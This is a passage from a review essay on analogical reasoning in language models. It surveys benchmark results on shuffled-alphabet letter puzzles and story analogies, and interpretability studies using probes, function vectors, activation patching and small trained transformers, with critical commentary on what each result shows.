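So a dictionary can contain features that no person listed. It also meets one requirement of a projection model, that the candidate features be fixed before anyone judges the comparison. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) uses a dictionary to find concepts missing from a hand-made list, then keeps the 20 features that correlate most strongly with correct answers. This selection again depends on outside information, in this case the answers.

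A fixed dictionary cannot easily supply a feature it lacked when training ended. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. Hofstadter's population shadow, the shortage of births after a war, is probably too rare to have its own feature in any existing dictionary. A model could still represent it by combining features for births, wars and something blocking a flow. Projecting onto the blocking feature would connect it with a rain shadow, if that feature exists and is general enough.

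A fixed dictionary can therefore represent, at least in principle, an analogy that depends on a known property in a new place. When an analogy creates the property it depends on, as Goodman suggested metaphors may do, the dictionary can represent it only if the new property is a combination of old ones.

A more recent method doesn't need a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this partly as a response to the difficulty of interpreting what sparse autoencoders produce. A description can combine familiar words in new ways, so it could describe a population shadow without a feature reserved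 for one. Since the second model turns descriptions back into vectors, it might also provide a direction for a newly described property. That direction would need the same tests on new material as any other projection to establish whether it matches the thing to its analogue.

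## Experiments on how language models complete analogies

Features and directions inside a language model are evidence about analogy only if the model can make analogies. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models can, mostly over letter-string puzzles like Copycat's.

### From GPT-3 to scrambled alphabets

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with people on tasks including letter strings and digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one missing. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings, with no special training on the tasks.

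GPT-3 may have read so many similar puzzles that it could complete these without working out any relation. To test this, Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet in *Response* (2023). Suppose the shuffled alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t*. If *xylk* changes to *xylw*, then *wbfz* should change to *wbft*, because *w* now follows *k* and *t* follows *z*. The relation is the same as in an ordinary puzzle, but the sequences are very unlikely to occur in a model's training text.

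Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test on people and three GPT models. They shuffled 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply on the altered ones. The models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked, so the instructions were not the main obstacle.

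| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest form (average over all alphabets) | 75% | 45% |
| Letter strings with one complication, such as a reversed target | 36% | 27% |
| Digit matrices, original form | 72% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% |
| Digit matrices, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against GPT-4, because moving the blank away from the last cell doesn't change the rule, and people did no worse. But the format may explain part of GPT-4's drop, since a language model writes by continuing a text from its end, which suits a blank in the last cell. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that in the original tests GPT-4 picked the analogous story in 16 of 18 problems when that story came first, but in only 11 when it came second.

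Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, where they attributed the errors to difficulty with counting. To find the letter two places after *v* in a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to locate *v* in a list, and language models of that time counted badly. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, it used the code to look up positions, and its accuracy was no longer significantly different from people's. The paper's error tables imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did about equally well on a newly invented alphabet, so it can't simply have memorised the puzzles.

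The reply gives good evidence that GPT-4 could often find the rule. Its evidence that counting was the only difficulty is weaker, because GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length first.

The reply also shows that measured accuracy depends heavily on which answers count as correct. In the shuffled alphabet, the intended rule for changing *xklyw* to *xylkw* is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Valid alternative rules like this explained 46% of GPT-4's errors and, in Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's.

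### Current models

The best models of 2026 have very little trouble with these puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 of them each.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
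| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

On steps of two letters, four of the five models scored higher than the people in Webb's experiment, who averaged 51.5%. All the puzzles used the same shuffled alphabet and have probably been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. But GLM-5.3 could also have trained on them and did badly, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's score.

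The low scores are also hard to interpret, because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer. On puzzles that require correcting one wrong letter, with steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. GPT-4 with code had failed all ten of its puzzles of this type, but all its answers followed a valid alternative rule. The newer models' answers may also have followed such rules.

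Letter strings are a narrow test. *ARCANA* (Chen, 2026) used analogies between real objects or physical phenomena and patterns on a grid. People solved these reliably, and a range of language models did distinctly worse. Results on stories depend heavily on the model. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate how closely 20 candidate stories paralleled a given one. The right answers were stories that illustrated the same proverb. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked a right story above a wrong one 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so 45% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

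An experiment in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing how a solver selects features. In one problem, *horse*, *cat* and *dog* each go with four asterisks, *ant* and *bee* with six exclamation marks, and *chicken* with two exclamation marks. The solver has to say what goes with *human*. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs, and asterisks stand for mammals.

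Nobody names either feature, and animals have many others. The best model did at least as well as people in every condition of this study, and better where several features combined. So a language model can work out from examples alone which features matter. In most of the studies of projection, the experimenters did this step themselves. But several examples give much more guidance than the single sentence "the moneylender is a shark".

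Musker and colleagues' other study used relations between words. If *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, then *oval* should go with c c. The best models again matched people on the basic version, but changing the order of the lines or adding an irrelevant one, such as *pillow*, lowered the models' performance more than people's.

### Information that is present and information that is used

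A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. Like the earlier tests on word vectors, a probe can show that information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

McGovern and colleagues' work shows how a probe can mislead. They looked for phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that echo one another in form, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". Probes on a small Llama model ranked the matching phrases with a mean average precision of 0.93, while Llama models that were simply given the question scored below 0.18. Ranking phrases only by how close they were to each other in the sermon scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually come one after another. The probe may therefore have picked up little more than position, in which case its high score doesn't show that the models contain knowledge missing from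 their answers.

With stories, the best learned probe scored only 0.35, while raw distance, measured as the cosine between whole hidden states, scored 0.32. Neither method detected much information about the analogies in these models, which could not do the task.

### Function vectors

The method behind most of the causal studies comes from work on learning from examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a language model will usually supply its opposite. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Eric Todd and colleagues, looked for the parts of the model that carry the task. The procedure has four steps:

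1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate one task, and record the average output of each attention head.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything.
3. In these spoiled prompts, replace the output of one head at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects across many tasks and add up their average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

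Todd and colleagues used ten attention heads in the model GPT-J. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) applied the same test to 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. When researchers add a function vector to the hidden state, the model can carry out the task even if the prompt contains no examples. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applied the method to models that also accept images.

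This intervention is evidence that a model can represent a relation separately from the words that illustrate it. That doesn't fit raw distance or local similarity, which both ignore the relation. But it doesn't show that the model adds an offset, as in the parallelogram rule. A function vector only has to determine what the later layers compute. That would explain how a single vector can produce opposites, although no single offset can.

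### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a case in which the model does seem to add an offset. Each layer of a language model adds its output o to the hidden state x:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+o$$

After each layer of a language model, researchers can convert the hidden state into a guess at the next word. When GPT-2 Medium answered a question about the capital of Poland, the best guess was *Poland* up to layer 18 and *Warsaw* at layer 19. The change came from layer 19's feedforward network, which processes each position separately and adds its output, a vector *o*, to the hidden state. If adding *o* turns *Poland* into *Warsaw*, then *o* acts like the difference *Warsaw* − *Poland*, and adding it to *China* should give *Beijing*.

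To test this, Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts of repeated nonsense, such as "table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict *China* and contain nothing about capital cities. They then replaced the output of six feedforward networks with the vector o from the question about Poland. On average, the correct capital rose from about 10th place among the model's guesses to about 3rd, and it ranked first in 21% of cases. The correct answer ranked first in 54% of cases with a vector for capitalising words, and in 8% with one for the past tense.

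These success rates are modest, but each vector came from a single example and moved the right answers up in contexts where nothing else favoured them. The effect on capitals was smaller in the larger GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the mechanism in relations where several words share an answer or one word has several answers, which matches the failures of word-vector offsets.

The result supports the parallelogram rule for a few one-to-one relations, but GPT-2 obtained the offset differently. The rule calculates it by subtracting the vectors of two words in the problem, whereas GPT-2's feedforward network supplied it from its own weights. For capitals, the relation was also already named in the question. The experiment therefore shows how a model applies a relation, but not how it discovers one from a pair of words.

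### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied both steps in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. One of their problems was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They kept only problems that required an analogy. The model had to state both facts correctly when asked directly, so that missing knowledge could not explain a failure. It also had to fail when the prompt left out *Jane Austen* or the whole first pair, which ruled out answering from *1984* alone. The models answered between 43% and 57% of the remaining problems correctly.

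In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to one part of the problem at a time. Blocking *Persuasion* made little difference, but blocking *Jane Austen* or *1984* in the middle and upper layers considerably impaired performance. The final position thus seems to get its information about the first pair from *Jane Austen*, whose hidden state already contains information about *Persuasion*.

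They then tested what those hidden states contain. They copied the state for *Jane Austen* into a second prompt, which listed pairs with their relations ("Japan is to Tokyo: capital of") and ended with *Persuasion* and the copied state. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. By this test, the states contained facts about the individual names whether or not the model had solved the problem, but the relation was missing much more often when the model had failed.

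This second method only reads information out of the copied state, and it may overstate what that state contains. The new prompt names the book, so the model could work out the relation while processing that prompt, even if the copied state contained only facts about Austen. The corresponding test for *1984* names George Orwell, who is the answer to the problem. The gap between successes and failures still needs explaining, but could partly reflect how easy each pair is to relate.

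Lee and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair in each with a pair that had the same relation, taken from a problem the model had got right. This fixed about a third of the failures. For the rest, they copied the hidden state of the second name into the position of the word *as*, which links the two halves of the analogy.

| Failures | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
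|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| Share of the rest fixed by copying | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| Fixed in total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

In Llama-2-13B, for example, 67.7% of the failures remained after the first step, and copying fixed 25.9% of those, or another 17.5% of all failures.

A first pair that had worked before still left more than 60% of the failures in place, which suggests that finding the relation was not the only obstacle. Copying the state to *as* then fixed some of the remaining failures, using only information the model had already computed. In those cases, the useful information was present at one position but had not reached another. Lee and colleagues therefore conclude that applying a relation is often as much of a bottleneck as encoding it. They contrast this with people, who mainly have difficulty finding the relation and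 can usually apply it once they have it.

The percentages are upper estimates because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of source and target layer and reported the best one, and because any change to a prompt will correct some wrong answers by chance. Copying in the state of an unrelated name would be a useful comparison. The experiments covered only three relations: authors, composers and official languages.

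The study's last part concerns stories, and here the evidence is closest to structure-mapping. The models had to choose between an analogous story and one that shared nouns with the original. Lee and colleagues compared the hidden states of all the words in two stories and counted mutual best matches, in which each word is the other's nearest by cosine. The score is

$$M=\frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\text{number of words in the shorter story}}$$

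with words counted as tokens. When a model chose correctly, this score was higher for the analogous story than for the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. In one example *water* matched *air* and *house* matched *lungs*. When a model chose wrongly, the distractor had the higher score in most layers.

Mutual best matches resemble the one-to-one mapping in Gentner's theory, but the score uses raw distance, so it shows that the two models of analogy can work together. If earlier layers have moved words with the same role close to each other, nearness is enough to pair them. A probe distinguished analogous stories from distractors with 83% accuracy in the middle layers. Neither result comes from an intervention, so the language models may not use these matches to choose a story. Some of the matches could also come from similar sentence structure.

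### A small transformer with two domains

Researchers can't easily see how a commercial model learned to make analogies, but they can train a small model and observe how it learns. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) invented two domains of ten entities each. Every ordered pair of entities in the first domain has a relation, chosen at random from 10,000 labels, and the corresponding pair in the second domain has the same relation. If relation 512 leads from entity 3 to entity 7, it also leads from 3's counterpart to 7's counterpart.

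Minegishi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Theirs had one layer and one attention head. They trained it on three kinds of fact: single relations, chains of two relations, and statements, written with a special mapping symbol, that one entity is the counterpart of another. They held back 10% of the chains and 10% of the counterpart statements for testing.

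The model first memorised the training facts, then learned to complete new chains, and only later learned to name counterparts it had never seen. This last ability never appeared with only 100 relation labels, and with 1,000 it appeared but later vanished. It also failed when too many relations were missing, and grew worse as the match between the domains became less exact. Wider models did not always do better. Deeper models that had failed did well with a different learning rate.

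Minegishi and colleagues tracked three quantities during training. The first, called Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between counterparts:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,|h_i-h_j|^2$$

where h is an entity's embedding and A is 1 for counterparts and 0 for all other pairs. The second was how strongly the mapping symbol attended to the entity before it. The third was the cosine between the vector f for the mapping symbol and the offset from an entity to its counterpart. Energy fell and attention rose before the model began to succeed on new counterparts, and the cosine rose along with its success. This suggests that the model first arranges the two domains in matching shapes and then adds f to get from one to the other:

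$$\text{counterpart}\approx\text{entity}+f$$

This is the parallelogram rule again, with the offset learned as a separate symbol. The cosine is the more important measurement, because energy alone would not support this conclusion. Energy measures how close counterparts are, not whether their offsets match. If two pairs of counterparts both have the offset (3, 0), one vector maps both pairs, and the squared distances add up to 18. If the offsets are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the squared distances add up to only 2, but no single vector maps both pairs.

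How much we can conclude about relations from this result depends on the number of labels. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 labels, almost every label used in a domain belongs to just one pair. An entity and its counterpart then share features that no other entity has, such as being the first entity in relation 512, and a model could match them by those features without aligning any structure. With 100 labels, more than half of the pairs share a label with another pair, so single labels identify entities less well, and the model failed in this condition. The result is compatible with structure-mapping, but matching by single labels could also explain it.

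The test is also small. With ten entities per domain, there are only ten correspondences, so holding back 10% leaves one to test in each training run. A version with 100 entities gave the same general result.

Minegishi and colleagues then gave a similar puzzle to Gemma 2, a family of trained language models. In the prompt, entity 1 has relation *a* to 2 and relation *b* to 3, while entity 6 has relation *a* to 4 and relation *b* to 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, then 3 corresponds to 7. The smaller model gave 7 a probability of 0.74. Energy fell in the later layers as the right answer became more probable, and the same happened in Llama models and on a set of ordinary verbal analogies. But when they removed the markers around the entity numbers, the probability of 7 dropped to 0.09. They describe much of their evidence for the mechanism as correlational and list stronger interventions as future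 work.

### Passing on a property

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) define analogy differently, as inferring that two things that share some properties probably share another. For example, a model learns that chairs are for resting, that sofas are for resting, and that sofas are furniture. They then test whether the model concludes that chairs are furniture.

Xu and colleagues proved when this happens in a simplified transformer. Each entity starts with a vector perpendicular to all the others, and training adjusts a matrix V that transforms these vectors. Learning that chairs and sofas have the same use makes V·chair and V·sofa point in nearly the same direction, so whatever later layers learn about sofas also applies to chairs.

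Whether the model succeeds depends on the order of training. It succeeds if it learns all the facts together, or learns the two shared uses before it learns that a sofa is furniture. It fails if it learns last that sofas are for resting, even though it has seen the same facts by the end. In the proof, this failure is partly a result of keeping V fixed during the second phase of training. But GPT-2 failed in the same way when Xu and colleagues trained all its parts throughout. They also trained three existing language models on facts about everyday things. The table gives the success rate, with the cosine between the two entities in brackets.

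| Model | All facts together | "Sofa is furniture" last | "Sofas are for resting" last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100% (0.995) | 100% (0.80) | 1% (0.43) |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
| Qwen-3-8B, selected activations | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

The experiment varied the order of training, so the table is good evidence that order affects success. The role of similarity is less certain, because the cosines were only measured afterwards. They are lowest in the column with the most failures, but they don't track success closely. In Llama, for example, the middle column has a slightly lower cosine than the first but a higher success rate.

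This is the clearest support for the distance account among the studies of mechanism. A property passes from one thing to another because their vectors lie close together after the transformation. The transformation is the same for every pair, so it amounts to a fixed W = VᵀV. But in Qwen-3-8B, the cosine between whole hidden states separated the three conditions less well. Xu and colleagues got the pattern in the table by keeping only the strongest 20% of the activations in part of the network. At least in the largest model, they had to select activations before the distance became informative.

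Projection is attractive because an analogy can hold for only some features. A model that brought its representations of *moneylender* and *shark* together would conclude that moneylenders have fins. The task also avoids this difficulty, because each pair of entities shares one property and everything learned about one should transfer to the other.

### From networks to minds

Musker and colleagues think language models may offer a how-possibly explanation of human analogy, which describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour. They think the models are unlikely to offer a how-actually explanation, which describes the mechanism that does produce it, because irrelevant lines and changes of order affect models and people differently.

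A how-possibly explanation is still useful. Language models have no built-in machinery for analogy and learn mainly by predicting text, so their success makes it harder to argue that analogy must depend on special innate structure. Musker and colleagues draw this conclusion, though they accept that models need far more language than a child hears. The models' success doesn't refute structure-mapping as an account of how people draw analogies. A trained network might have learned to align relations, as Lee's results on stories hint, in which case structure-mapping would describe the network too.

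Interventions give stronger evidence about how a network completes analogies than any experiment has given about how people do, but that evidence applies only to the network. When Lee and colleagues correct an answer by copying a hidden state, they learn where Gemma-7B loses information. People seem to have less trouble at that step, which is a reason to think that they use a different mechanism. Webb and colleagues suggest that behaviour may differ too, since a network may have only one of two abilities that go together in people, such as analogy and counting.

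Outside researchers can't examine the internal states of the models that score best on analogies, such as GPT-5.4. The evidence about mechanisms comes instead from GPT-2, open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and single-layer transformers. A stronger model may solve the same problems by writing out its reasoning step by step, which none of these experiments on hidden states covers.

Results from networks are most useful to psychology when they predict behavior that people might not show. Xu's result on training order is a good candidate. One group of people could learn that two unfamiliar objects have the same use before learning the category of one of them, and another could learn the same facts in the order in which the networks fail. If the second group made the inference just as easily, which seems likely for adults who can recall all the facts, that would be evidence against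 this mechanism as an explanation of how people make such inferences.
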